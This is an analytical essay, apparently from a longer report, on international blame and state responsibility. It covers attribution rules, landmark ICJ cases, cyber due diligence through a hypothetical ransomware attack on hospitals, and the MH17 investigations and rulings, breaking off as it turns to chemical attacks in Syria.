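A government that withdraws an accusation may find that its public still believes it. In August 2003, five months after the invasion of Iraq, a Washington Post poll found that 69% of Americans thought it at least likely that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in the September 2001 attacks. President Bush said on 17 September 2003 that there was no evidence of this. In 2004, the national commission on the attacks found no working partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. In June 2007, 41% of Americans still told Newsweek's pollsters that Saddam's government had been directly involved. The questions differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but a large minority still held the belief almost four years after Bush's statement.

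The Bush administration reinforced an existing belief that Saddam Hussein was involved in the September 11 attacks. In a Time/CNN poll two days after the attacks, 78% thought his involvement likely. He was a familiar enemy, and the public had little else to go on. Officials then often spoke of Iraq and the attacks together, usually without stating a link outright. This made it easy for Bush to disclaim the accusation, but it also meant that many people had no clear moment when they learned it was wrong.

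Blame also affects what people want done. *Framing the Origins of COVID-19* cites several studies in which blaming an identifiable person or group made people angrier and more ready for retribution. It also notes that people are more likely to protest when the blame is specific, even if it is inaccurate. The Iraq case shows that a leader who corrects a mistaken belief about blame cannot count on that to prepare the public for a settlement. It cannot show whether such a belief blocks a settlement, because the United States had overthrown the government it would have had to settle with.

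### When leaders would rather not blame

Leaders in trouble at home do not reliably start conflicts abroad. Scholars have spent decades looking for "diversionary conflict", in which a government uses force to distract its public. Some statistical studies find that American presidents use force more often when the economy is weak, while others find no connection. One possible reason for the lack of a clear link is that rivals notice a leader's difficulties and avoid provoking him. Taylor Fravel examined two cases that should fit the theory, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, and found little support for it in either.

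Fravel had earlier found something close to the opposite in China, which had offered substantial compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often when its leaders faced unrest at home and wanted their neighbours' help or at least quiet borders. These studies are about force and territory, not accusations. A government risks much less by accusing a rival than by going to war, so leaders may use blame as a diversion more often than they use force.

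Trump played down China's blame when he wanted something from Beijing. He signed a trade agreement with China on 15 January 2020, and nine days later publicly thanked President Xi Jinping for China's efforts and transparency over the virus. Even on 13 March, the day after Zhao's tweets, he praised Beijing for sharing data and said the claim about the army did not reflect his discussions with Xi, according to ABC News' *US-China tensions intensify over comments American military might have brought coronavirus*.

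President Trump could make an agreement without withdrawing an accusation. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic. Less than a month later, American and Chinese negotiators in Geneva agreed to suspend most of the tariffs they had just imposed on each other. The page stayed up, and few American voters seem to have noticed a contradiction.

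## When a state is legally responsible for what others do

Politicians can blame a foreign government without proof, but a state must meet fixed conditions to hold another legally responsible. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out most of these conditions in its Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. The Articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them, but courts treat much of their content as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

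### A gang that attacks hospitals

Suppose a ransomware gang shuts down 30 hospitals abroad. Police in the host state, where the gang's members live, have ignored several foreign requests to arrest them because the gang never attacks domestic networks. Officials there know about the gang, but they did not order the attack, pay for it or choose the hospitals.

On these facts, the victim state would fail to attribute the attack to the host state under any of the five Articles it could invoke.

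| Article | The state answers for | Why the gang falls outside | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Its own organs, such as ministries, courts, police and armed forces | The hackers hold no public office | They are serving officers on duty |
| 5 | People or firms that its law empowers to exercise public authority, when they use that authority | No law gives the gang any public power | The gang works for a firm with legal powers over state network security, and attacks while using them |
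| 7 | Officials acting in their official capacity, even against orders | There are no officials in the gang | An intelligence officer uses his agency's authority to join in, although his superiors forbade it |
| 8 | People who act on its instructions or under its direction or control | Nobody in government directed the attack | An official orders the attack or picks the hospitals |
| 11 | Conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own | The government denies any connection | The government takes over the attack and uses it for its own ends |

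The same malware attack could make a state responsible or not, depending on the attacker's link to that state. If a military unit had attacked the hospitals, the attack would be attributable to the state under Article 4, with no need to prove control. Malik and colleagues point out that this would hold even if the unit had used an autonomous system. The Articles also leave a gap for states that help criminals. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act, but the Article does not cover help to a private gang.

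Even with attribution settled, the victim state would have to name an obligation that the attack had breached. The ban on intervention, for example, covers coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself, and a gang that only wants money isn't trying to change government policy. A claim that the attack violated the victim's sovereignty might be stronger, although governments disagree about how sovereignty applies to cyber operations.

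### How much control is enough

Most of the legal argument about proxies concerns Article 8, because "control" could mean anything from paying a group's wages to directing each raid. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, considered the question after the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government in the 1980s. According to the ICJ's summary of its 1986 judgment, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, the judges found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force, but did not hold it responsible for the contras' alleged atrocities. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which these took place. An American manual that encouraged the contras to break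 humanitarian law was not enough to make the United States responsible for their acts.

The United States still lost the case. By twelve votes to three, the judges held that it had intervened unlawfully by arming and training the contras. They also held it responsible for mining Nicaraguan harbours, because people it paid had laid the mines on its instructions. A state can therefore be responsible for the help it gives a group without being responsible for everything the group does.

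The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges applied only if the Bosnian war was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for the government in Belgrade. The tribunal's successor, IRMCT, reproduces the main passages in *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*. For an organised armed group, the appeal judges required only "overall control". The state must do more than pay, train and equip the group, and must help to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. It need not choose the targets or order each operation. The judges reasoned that members of such a group obey its commanders, so a state that controls the group as a whole controls what they do.

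The International Court of Justice (ICJ) had to choose between the two tests when Bosnia sued Serbia over genocide. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men at Srebrenica in July 1995. The court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records that Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support and paid some of their officers. The judges kept the effective control test, which required Bosnia to show that Belgrade had given instructions or exercised control in each operation in which the violations occurred. Bosnia could not show this. All the indications were that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade.

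The ICJ gave two reasons for rejecting the overall control test. The tribunal's job was to try individuals, not to rule on state responsibility, and the looser test would make states responsible for too much conduct that was not their own. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, criticised both reasons. He had sat on the Tadić appeal and was defending his own court, but his criticism of the first reason has merit. The tribunal had turned to the general law of state responsibility because humanitarian law had no test of its own. The ICJ's second reason is harder to dismiss because it depends on how much a state should be responsible for, not on either court's jurisdiction.

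Neither test would help the hospitals. The tribunal applied overall control only to groups organised along military lines. For a private individual or a looser group, it required specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterwards. Many ransomware operations resemble a market, in which developers supply malware to "affiliates" who choose their own victims. A gang with a strict hierarchy would come closer to what the tribunal meant by an organised group, but the host state in the example has not helped to plan anything.

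### Tehran and adoption afterwards

Article 11 covers conduct that a state did not commit but later adopts as its own. On 4 November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In May 1980 the ICJ ruled that Iran had breached its duty to protect the embassy, but it did not find that the militants had been acting for the state at the start. On 17 November 1979 Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had announced that the embassy and hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the deposed Shah. The court treated the occupation after that announcement as an act of Iran and the militants as its agents.

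The judges could rule without knowing who had planned the seizure because Iran had made the occupation its own policy. Governments rarely do this after cyberattacks, and those accused almost always deny involvement. Praising the attackers would probably not amount to adopting the attack. In the Bosnian case, Bosnia relied on a declaration the Belgrade government made in 2005, after television showed a paramilitary unit murdering six prisoners near Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice considered the declaration political and not an admission. If the host state in the ransomware example offered to unlock the hospitals' files in return for an end to sanctions, it would be doing much the same as Khomeini did.

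Iran released the last hostages in January 1981 under a deal that Algeria brokered, and the United States dropped its claim for compensation at the ICJ. The two governments made the deal while they were bitterly hostile and still disagreed about who had wronged whom.

### The duty to stop harm from your own territory

The victim state's best claim would be that the host state's police, a state organ under Article 4, failed to act. The victim state would not have to attribute the attack itself to the host state, but it would have to show that the host state had an obligation to act. The obligation usually invoked is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm other states.

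The classic case began on 22 October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and 44 sailors died. Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but the ICJ found no proof of this. In 1949 it held Albania responsible without deciding who had laid them, because Albania had watched the channel too closely not to know about the minelaying and had not warned the ships. The judges accepted that a victim state can seldom collect direct proof on another state's territory, so they allowed it to rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

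Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of an online guide to cyber law hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, treats it as binding but calls the matter controversial. France described it in 2019 as a customary obligation that extends to the acts of non-state groups, and Estonia took a similar position in 2021, as CCDCOE records. Israel, New Zealand, Canada and the United Kingdom, which won the Corfu Channel case, have put it among the voluntary norms of responsible behaviour.

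Sceptics argue that a customary rule forms only when states act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, and that too few have done so in cyberspace. Supporters reply that the duty is general and needs no separate version for cyberspace. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, take a middle course, arguing that a patchwork of existing protective obligations applies. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* describes differences between European and Chinese views, but the division does not simply follow the rivalry between Western governments and their opponents.

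In May 2021, a UN group of governmental experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed that a state should take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end harmful activity on its territory. They avoided the disagreement by listing this among the voluntary norms and leaving its legal force unsettled. They reached the agreement only weeks after Washington had publicly blamed Russian intelligence for the SolarWinds hacking campaign.

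If the duty is binding, the claim over the hospitals has a good chance of succeeding. The foreign requests for arrest show that the host state knew about the gang, and its police were able to act. It could reply that it knew nothing about this particular attack, but that would be less convincing after repeated attacks. The state would not have to guarantee that it stopped attacks. In the Bosnian case, the judges described a comparable duty, to prevent genocide, as a duty to use all means reasonably available. A host state that investigated promptly would probably have a defence even if it failed. A government with few trained investigators would be expected to do less than one with a large cyber police force.

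### Proof, reparation and countermeasures

A court needs stronger proof to find that a state committed an atrocity than to find a lesser breach. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had occurred and was attributable to Serbia, but for the failure to prevent or punish genocide it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. Serbia lost only on prevention and punishment. Its leaders had influence over the Bosnian Serbs, could hardly have been unaware of a serious risk of genocide once Bosnian Serb forces decided to take Srebrenica, and did nothing to prevent it. They had also failed to hand over General Ratko Mladić, whom the Yugoslavia tribunal had charged with genocide.

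The standard of proof for attacks on hospitals is harder to predict, since accusing a state of one might not count as a charge of exceptional gravity. Whatever the standard, judges can't weigh secret intelligence that a claimant won't show them.

A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology. In the Srebrenica case, Bosnia received only a declaration from the court that Serbia had broken its obligations. The judges were not certain enough that Serbian efforts would have averted the genocide, so they awarded no money for the failure to prevent it. Causation was simpler in the Corfu Channel case, where a warning would have kept the ships out of the minefield, and Albania had to pay £843,947. The hospitals would face the same difficulty as Bosnia, because the host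 state could argue that if it had arrested these hackers, others would have attacked from somewhere else.

An injured state can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally breach its obligations to the wrongdoer but which Article 22 excuses. They must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it. No judge has to approve them first, but a government that retaliates against a state that was not responsible is itself in breach of its obligations.

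Whether due diligence is a binding duty therefore affects how the victim state may lawfully respond. If it is binding, the victim state could lawfully suspend a trade concession until the host state's police acted. It might even be allowed to break into the gang's servers in the host state to recover the keys to the hospitals' files. Without a prior breach by the host state, the same break-in might violate its sovereignty. Three weeks after the Corfu explosions, Britain swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The ICJ held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania was responsible for the explosions. Governments often prefer unfriendly but lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats, which they can take without proving that anyone broke the law.

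### Why states rarely sue

The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented, either in advance or for that case. Bosnia could sue only because a clause in the Genocide Convention sends disputes to the court. That clause did not allow the judges to decide whether the same killings were war crimes. The convention dates from 1948, but no state had sued another under it before, according to *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007). Bosnia filed its claim in 1993 and waited almost 14 years for the judgment. Treaties also gave the governments that pursued Russia over MH17 a forum for their claims, but a state harmed by ransomware may have no suitable treaty with the state hosting the attackers.

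A state that does get to court has to prove its case, sometimes with evidence its opponent holds. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the judges did not order Serbia to produce the unedited documents Bosnia had asked for. The accused state may also stay away, as the United States did in the main phase of the Nicaragua case and Iran did in the hostages case. Judges can still rule, but nobody cross-examines the claimant's witnesses. Many potential claimants also hack other governments, so a precedent they won could be used against them.

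States do not always comply with a judgment. The United States rejected the Nicaragua ruling and paid nothing, and Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after voters replaced the government that brought it. Albania paid Britain only in the 1990s, after communist rule ended. Serbia arrested Mladić in 2011, four years after the judgment, while it was seeking to join the European Union. All three settlements came when political relations changed. Three famous cases are too few for a general rule, and the parties were arguing about more than facts. But the ICJ's findings, though about as authoritative as findings can be, did not produce a settlement on their own.

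### Should the control test be looser?

Rowe's *In Search of Lost Crime* (2025) argues that the ICJ should adopt the overall control test for armed conflicts. Non-international conflicts more than doubled between 2001 and 2016, and armed groups now commit many of the atrocities that state forces once committed. Some have foreign sponsors; Iran, for example, sponsors Hezbollah. Under the present test, a sponsor that plans a campaign but leaves individual raids to local commanders can escape responsibility for those raids. It can also keep its orders secret, so the victim's claim may fail even when such orders exist.

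This is a good argument where judges examine the evidence, but governments also use the law of attribution to justify countermeasures that no judge has reviewed. Under the effective control test, a government that wants to retaliate for a proxy's attack needs evidence about that particular attack, and investigators may discover a mistake or a forgery while looking for it. Under the overall control test, the government would only need to identify the group and show its general ties to a sponsor, so anyone who could imitate the group convincingly could make the sponsor appear legally responsible. Article 4 already creates this danger for groups that are part of a state, as the hackers framed by the Olympic Destroyer forgery may be, and the overall control test would extend it to private groups.

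Rowe limits the proposal to armed conflict, where sponsors usually leave more evidence of their involvement than they do after a cyberattack. That limit seems sensible. Peacetime ransomware would stay under the stricter test, but the overall control test would not cover a government that merely tolerated the attackers anyway. Some lawyers would instead make states responsible for complicity in a private group's crimes. A sponsor would then be responsible for the help it gave, in proportion to its extent, and the victim would not have to treat the group as part of the state.

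For the hospitals, due diligence is the more promising rule to strengthen, and it carries less risk of wrongful retaliation. A state wrongly accused of ordering an attack can only deny it, but a state accused of harbouring the attackers can investigate and arrest them without admitting that it ordered the attack.

In 2021 the United States accused Russia of sheltering ransomware gangs rather than directing them. In January 2022 the FSB announced that it had detained members of the REvil gang at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation soon collapsed.

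## MH17: twelve years of investigations, vetoes and rulings

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, a Boeing 777 flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, over the part of eastern Ukraine where pro-Russian separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died, 80 of them children, and about two-thirds of the victims were Dutch. Safety investigators, police, a criminal court, a UN agency and a human rights court have since examined the case. Russia has rejected all their findings against it.

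Governments agreed at first. On 21 July 2014 the UN Security Council, including Russia, unanimously adopted Resolution 2166, which called for a "full, thorough and independent international investigation" and demanded that those responsible be held to account and that states cooperate. The Dutch and their partners still cite its demand for accountability, and Russia still cites the word "independent".

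### The missile and the field

Ukraine had the right to run the accident inquiry because the aircraft crashed on its territory, but it handed the work to the Netherlands. In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that the warhead of a Buk, a Russian-made mobile anti-aircraft system, had exploded just outside the cockpit. Its evidence included the pattern of damage and small bow-tie-shaped pieces of steel, one of them found in the body of a crew member. The board could narrow the launch site only to an area of 320 square kilometres. It did not say who had fired, because international rules limit accident inquiries to preventing accidents and exclude questions of blame.

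The Dutch Safety Board criticised Ukraine for not fully closing its airspace after a Ukrainian military transport was shot down at more than 6,000 metres (about 19,700 feet). Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet.

A Joint Investigation Team (JIT) of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine carried out the criminal investigation. In 2016 it announced that the missile had been fired from farmland near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory. Investigators traced the launcher's route using photographs, videos, witnesses, phone-mast data and intercepted calls. They found that it had been brought from Russia on a trailer and taken back after the attack with one missile missing. In 2018 the team matched marks on the launcher to one filmed in a Russian army convoy in June 2014, and traced it to the 53rd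 Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk.

Very little of this depended on secret intelligence. The United States said it had detected the launch, but it never released the satellite images. Even so, the public evidence did not persuade everyone on the accusing side. In 2019 the Malaysian prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, whose police belonged to the investigation team, said there was no proof against Russia.

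### Russia's successive accounts

Russian officials and the state-owned firm that makes the Buk, Almaz-Antey, have offered several explanations.

| Date | Account | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Radar showed a Ukrainian Su-25 attack jet close to the airliner | The damage came from a Buk warhead, and Russia's own later radar data showed no jet |
| 2015 | Almaz-Antey: a Buk missile, but fired from near Zaroshchenske, which it said Ukraine held | The JIT found that the separatists held the area and that no launch took place there |
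| September 2016 | Newly found radar data showed no missile coming from separatist territory | Radar can miss a small, fast object |
| September 2018 | Serial numbers showed that the factory had sent the missile to a unit in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 | This does not show who had it 28 years later |
| September 2025 | Separatists had captured the Buk from the Ukrainian army | It concedes that the separatists had the launcher |
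| July 2026 | Ukrainian forces shot the aircraft down | It contradicts the account of ten months earlier |

The 2025 account comes from Russia's court application, as summarised in JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision*. The 2026 account comes from Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted her as citing a Ukrainian Buk in the area and markings on missile fragments.

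An innocent government might also offer several explanations, as lawyers often do. But the sequence shows that evidence had some effect. After investigators published the damage, the Buk's manufacturer accepted that a Buk had shot down the plane, and the dispute shifted to where the launcher had been and whose it was. Russia dropped the explanations that had become untenable but still denied responsibility.

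### The tribunal that Russia vetoed

On 29 July 2015 the Security Council voted on a draft resolution from Malaysia and the other JIT countries to set up an international criminal tribunal for MH17. Eleven members voted in favour. China, Angola and Venezuela abstained, and Russia vetoed the draft.

The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, argued that the proposal was premature because the investigations had not finished, and that the Council had never before created a tribunal for the loss of an airliner. He said the downing was a crime, not a threat to international peace that would justify using the Council's binding powers. He also doubted that a tribunal could be impartial when Russia had no part in the criminal inquiry and the press had already declared it guilty.

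His first point was reasonable in July 2015, three months before the Dutch Safety Board reported, although it did not explain why Russia never returned to the idea. The argument about threats to peace was weaker, because in 1992 Russia had voted for binding sanctions on Libya over the bombing of two airliners. The complaint about impartiality was more serious, but a tribunal under the Security Council would have answered it better than anything that followed. Its judges would have come from many countries, and the accused would have had an internationally funded defence.

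The veto left the prosecution to the Netherlands, the country with the most victims, so Russia could object that the judges came from an interested party.

### The verdicts in The Hague

Dutch prosecutors charged four men who had held positions in the separatists' Donetsk People's Republic: the Russians Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky and Oleg Pulatov, and the Ukrainian Leonid Kharchenko. The trial began in March 2020. None of the four attended, but Pulatov sent lawyers, who challenged the prosecution's account of the missile and the launch site.

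On 17 November 2022 the court sentenced Girkin, Dubinsky and Kharchenko to life imprisonment for murdering 298 people. The three had not fired the missile, but the judges held them responsible for obtaining and deploying the launcher, even if its crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. The court acquitted Pulatov because the evidence did not show that he had contributed to the launch. Neither he nor the prosecutors appealed.

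Soldiers in an international war may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, so the judges had to decide whether the defendants had that protection. They applied the looser of the two tests for a state's control of an armed group and found that Russia had exercised overall control over the separatists since mid-May 2014, which made the war international. But because Russia had always denied that the men were fighting for it, they could not claim to be its soldiers, and this helped to convict them.

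Russia does not extradite its citizens, and the three remain outside Dutch custody. A Russian court jailed Girkin for extremism in 2024 after he criticised the conduct of the war in Ukraine. The JIT suspended its work in February 2023. It had found strong indications that President Putin approved the supply of the Buk, but not enough evidence to prosecute him, and it had not identified the crew. Radio Svoboda's *Суд визнав відповідальність Росії* noted on the twelfth anniversary that Dutch courts cannot try Putin anyway while he is head of state.

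### From talks to a complaint

The Netherlands and Australia formally held Russia responsible in May 2018, and the three governments began talks the following year. It was a rare case of an accused state negotiating with its accusers over the accusation itself. Russia walked out in October 2020, citing the case the Netherlands had brought against it at the European Court of Human Rights that July.

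That is some evidence that blame obstructs agreement, since a formal claim seems to have ended talks that political accusations had not. But it depends on accepting Moscow's explanation. The talks had produced nothing in a year and a half, and by then the murder trial was also under way.

On 14 March 2022, 18 days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the two countries took the case to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. The Dutch government said the timing was a coincidence and that it was responding to Russia's exit from the talks, according to NL Times.

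The ICAO Council, made up of 36 states elected by the agency's members, mostly adopts technical standards. But under Articles 84 to 88 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, it must also decide any disagreement over the convention that states cannot settle by negotiation, as Leloudas sets out in *The ICAO Council and Settlement of Differences between States*. A state that loses can appeal to the ICJ. Governments have rarely used the procedure, and Alshamsi and Sipos, in *The Legal Concerns of the Settlement Disputes by the Council*, take this as a sign that governments do not welcome it. Before MH17, the Council had never ruled on who was right in a dispute.

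Australia and the Netherlands relied on Article 3 bis, which bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States added it after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Russia contested the Council's jurisdiction and lost, then left the proceedings in June 2024. According to Kommersant's *МИД России*, Russia said it left because the Council had refused to hold an independent investigation and the Council's majority was biased.

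On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law", ICAO announced. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* reported a large majority but gave no figures. In its written decision of 30 June, the Council ordered the three governments to begin good-faith negotiations immediately on "full reparation", but it did not set an amount.

### Strasbourg

Nine days later the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case that had ended the talks, together with several that Ukraine had brought. Its Grand Chamber found unanimously that Russia had violated the right to life of the people on MH17. It also held that Russia's denials and failure to investigate had caused the relatives so much additional suffering as to amount to inhuman treatment.

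The judges held that Russia was responsible for the launch because it controlled the separatist territory, whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile. They therefore did not need to identify the crew, which the JIT had never managed to do. The ICJ's effective control test would have been much harder to meet without knowing who the crew were.

The Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia in March 2022, but the court kept jurisdiction over events up to September 2022. Russia did not take part in the later proceedings and refuses to recognise the judgment.

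### The appeal

Russia appealed against the aviation ruling to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. It was the first time Russia had brought a case to the court (Pezzano 2026, *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*). ICAO had not published the Council's decision, so the public first read it as an annex to Russia's application.

Russia's main argument is that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict. Under Article 89, the convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of the states concerned in case of war, whether they are belligerents or neutrals. The Council had read this narrowly. A state that acts in self-defence, or that obeys the laws of war in an armed conflict, does not violate Article 3 bis, but the article still protects civil aircraft from other attacks.

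Pezzano suggests a different answer, that an aggressor cannot escape a treaty by relying on a war it started. He concedes that this would be difficult to apply here because no authoritative body had found that Russia committed aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Relying on the war is also awkward for Russia, because claiming a belligerent's freedom of action means admitting to a war it denied being in at the time. Article 89 gives neutral states the same freedom, but a neutral has no obvious need of it unless it did something the treaty would otherwise prohibit.

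In case this argument fails, Russia also disputes the standard of proof, the treatment of evidence, the attribution of the launch to Russia and the extent of the Council's powers, according to the American Society of International Law.

Russia filed its memorial, the full written argument, on 29 June 2026. A few days earlier Maxim Musikhin, the foreign ministry's legal director, told RIA Novosti that the Dutch and Australian replies would come next, followed by a lengthy oral stage. On 5 November Zakharova said that the case had moved to the merits and that the Council's decision was frozen, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). She is right that the decision is frozen, because under Article 86 of the convention an appeal suspends a decision of this kind until the ICJ rules. Russia therefore has no duty to negotiate for now.

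In January 2024 the ICJ rejected Ukraine's claim that Russia had broken a treaty against financing terrorism by supplying the Buk. The judges held that the treaty's word "funds" does not cover weapons, so they did not decide who shot the aircraft down. Kommersant also reported that the court had already rejected accusations over MH17, which is misleading.

### State representatives, not judges

Zakharova's central objection to the ICAO ruling is that Council members are "merely representatives of ICAO member states", not independent judges or arbitrators. Her description is accurate. In a 2020 appeal by four Arab states that had closed their airspace to Qatar, the ICJ observed that the Council's power to settle disputes did not make it a judicial body. In a separate declaration, Kirill Gevorgian (2020), the court's Russian judge, warned that each state on the Council was likely to have its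 own political agenda.

But the court did not conclude that the Council's rulings were void. It upheld the Council's jurisdiction over the Qatari complaint, although the four states insisted that the real dispute was about terrorism, not aviation. The states that wrote the Chicago Convention knew that diplomats would vote on disputes, so they barred the parties from voting and allowed appeals to professional judges, the remedy Russia is now using. Russia accepted these terms when it joined the convention and has also used them to bring its own complaint. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* examines that complaint, which Russia brought to the same Council against 37 states over the airspace bans and aviation sanctions that followed the 2022 invasion.

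The objection is stronger against treating the vote as evidence. Governments that had spent three years imposing sanctions on Russia or arming Ukraine were hardly neutral, and Russia had lost its own seat on the Council in 2022. The number of votes in Montreal is therefore weak evidence of who shot down MH17, and the findings of the Dutch and Strasbourg judges are much stronger evidence.

Russia's other objection, that interested parties ran the inquiry, is also partly true. The Netherlands had lost almost 200 people. Ukraine supplied many of the intercepted calls and sat on the investigating team, even though it was a possible culprit and police would not normally let a suspect join an investigation. The later rulings do not fully solve this problem, because the ICAO Council and both courts relied heavily on the same team's evidence.

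Still, much of the evidence did not depend on Ukraine's honesty. Dutch investigators recovered the warhead fragments, members of the public posted photographs and videos of the launcher, and the convoy that carried it in June 2014 was filmed inside Russia. The Dutch institutions accused of bias also reached conclusions unwelcome to their own side. The Safety Board faulted Ukraine, a Dutch ally, over its airspace, and the court acquitted Pulatov against the prosecutors' case. Above all, Russia could have challenged the evidence before the ICAO Council and the European Court of Human Rights, but it chose to withdraw from both proceedings. The ICJ is the first body before which it has agreed to argue the facts to the end.

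### What the rulings changed

Russia has not paid compensation, handed over a suspect or changed its position in response to any of the rulings. In September 2026 the five JIT governments again demanded that Russia cooperate (Government of the Netherlands, *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States*, 2026). The Hague Insider's *Twelve years after MH17* (2026) found little new in the statement. Malaysia signed the statement, so the doubts its prime minister voiced in 2019 are no longer its official position.

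The rulings have given relatives an official account of what happened, and other governments an interpretation of Article 3 bis that covers armed conflict. If the ICJ upholds the Council, the order to negotiate will take effect again, and Article 88 requires ICAO's Assembly to suspend the voting rights of a state in default. Losing those rights is a modest penalty, and a court ruling would not make Russian negotiators offer anything.

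Clear proof still has its uses, but an admission might not have settled everything. In January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people, and admitted it within three days, but it is contesting the right of the ICAO Council to hear a complaint from Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain. Iran's application to the ICJ, published as *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2025), came five months before Russia's. The Qatari complaint, by contrast, ended in 2021 when the Gulf states settled their quarrel, without a ruling on who had been right.

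Article 3 bis already banned shooting at airliners, so no new ban was needed after MH17, and none followed. The rules for flying over war zones did have a gap. ICAO began work on it within weeks of the downing, while Russia and the West were accusing each other, and later issued guidance on how states and airlines should assess the risk. Nobody had to agree on who had fired the missile, since the advice was the same either way. Separately, a revision of the Council's 1957 rules for settling disputes was under way before the Council heard the MH17 claim. According to ICAO, the working group for that revision drew on experts from 23 countries, including Russia, Australia and the Netherlands.

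The guidance did not address the hardest problem, which is getting countries at war to close their own airspace. In a 2019 follow-up, the Dutch Safety Board found that airlines had become more careful but that these countries still seldom closed their skies. Closing airspace costs a government overflight fees and amounts to admitting that it has lost control of some of its territory, and the Chicago Convention leaves the decision to the state concerned.

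## International investigators and the chemical attacks in Syria

Nine days after vetoing a tribunal for MH17, Russia voted for an inquiry with the power to name whoever was using chemical weapons in Syria. Two years later it vetoed the inquiry's renewal, and other governments gave the job to an organisation in which no state has a veto. The accused Syrian government fell in December 2024, and its successor let the investigators in. This gives a rare chance to compare their conclusions from outside the country with their later findings inside it.

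### Ghouta, without a culprit

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held belt of suburbs and farmland around Damascus. The United States estimated that more than 1,400 people died. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in Damascus. Eight days earlier, according to The Durango Herald, Syria had agreed to let the team investigate an alleged attack in March on the village of Khan al-Asal, which the government blamed on rebels.

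The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, had asked the team to find out whether anyone had used chemical weapons but had not authorized it to say who, as Global Issues' *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013) explained. Sellström reported on 16 September that he had "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin rockets in three districts of Ghouta. Of the blood samples his team took, 85% tested positive. He also warned that people had brought other munitions to the rebel-held area during the inspection, so somebody might have tampered with the evidence.

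Governments on each side found support for their own version. Britain, France and the United States said the report left "no doubt" that the Syrian government was guilty, while Syria and Russia went on blaming the rebels. The inspectors had published the directions some of the rockets had come from, and Human Rights Watch used them to trace the launches to an army base. Independent engineers later calculated that one type of rocket could not have flown that far, which undermined the tracing but did not show who had fired the rockets.

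In December the team published its final report, which covered seven allegations. According to IELR Blog's *UN Commission Issues Report Confirming Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (2013), the team found that chemical weapons had been used at five of the sites, but with varying certainty. It claimed "clear and convincing" evidence only for Ghouta. It had "credible information" for Khan al-Asal, and only evidence that "suggests" chemical use for two small attacks.

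### A deal two days before the report

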